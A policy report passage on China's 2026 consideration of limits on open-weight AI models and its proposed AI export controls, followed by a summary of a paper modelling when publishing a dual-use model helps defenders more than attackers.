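China has gained the most from open weights and spent much of 2026 considering whether to restrict them. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them with officials, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from publishing them or allowed to offer them only within China. The Straits Times reported in July that the commerce ministry had since met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

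Later that month, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai AI conference that countries should encourage open source, but also called for better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees a tension between these goals that Beijing has not yet resolved. Open models bring Chinese companies foreign users, investors and cloud customers, and they help companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead officials to restrict open models, but doubts that political dissent will, because China already checks identities online and monitors what people publish.

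On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until November 15 and required companies to start registering certain transfers of these technologies immediately. The proposal would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and require licences to export AI that helps find software flaws. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

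China's stated reasons for considering limits on some AI exports include safety. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) cites the risk of "losing control over technologies" and of their spread to the wrong people. In this context, "losing control" seems to mean losing control of who has the technology. But a ministry spokesperson also told Xinhua that the restrictions were meant to keep AI under human control, so officials may have had both meanings in mind.

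The exemptions make the proposal a weak defence against catastrophe. Developers would get a nearly automatic licence to release AI technology as open source, and technology that is already public would need none. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through Chinese companies' websites and apps. The controls would mainly affect private transfers, such as installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre, even though a known customer is much easier to trace than thousands of anonymous downloads. This suggests officials cared more about keeping valuable technology than about preventing misuse of published models. The ban on malicious-code technology could still matter if officials decide it covers the weights of a general model that is very good at hacking.

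### When publishing a model makes people safer

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to compare the benefits and dangers of release. It assumes that a laboratory already has a model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders can each look for a substitute, such as a rival's model, and attackers can also steal one. Each group finds its substitute at a constant average rate, λ, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This probability is also the share of the model's usefulness that the group would gain from release at that point.

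In the paper's example, skilled attackers get substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After one year, releasing the model would add 39% of its usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding it hinders the defenders more. But the example also includes opportunists, such as amateur criminals, who have almost no way to get a substitute, so release would give them nearly 100% of the model's usefulness.

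The paper scores four policies on overall welfare, where higher is better, and repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The last column shows the results when those inputs can vary more widely.

| Policy | Score with example values | Best policy in | Best policy in, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model on controlled servers | −1.459 | 18.3% of cases | 32.3% |
| Give it to chosen defenders first, then publish | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
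| Publish at once with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured the most important ones, so these percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. The last column shows how much the result depends on the chosen ranges. The ranking also depends on the penalty for being unable to recall a published model, which is 0.38 for a model with safeguards in the example values. If that penalty were nearly twice as high, keeping the model on controlled servers would rank above publishing it at once with safeguards.

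With the paper's example values, giving defenders a head start worked best, but only if the laboratory waited about 1.7 years before publishing the model. At the paper's rates, the chosen defenders would then have a 72% chance of putting protection in place before attackers found a substitute or the laboratory published the model. An eleven-day head start, as long as the gap before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, would give them a 7% chance.

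Publishing a model is more attractive where many organisations can quickly use it for protection. A deployment-first country may have this advantage if its companies and public services already employ people who can run AI systems. But it also needs catastrophic-risk work to find out which models are too dangerous to publish, which may depend on the subject. Engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days, so a model that finds flaws may help defenders a great deal. A new virus could spread for months before scientists had tested a vaccine and factories had made enough of it, so defenders would gain much less from a published model that was equally good at biology.
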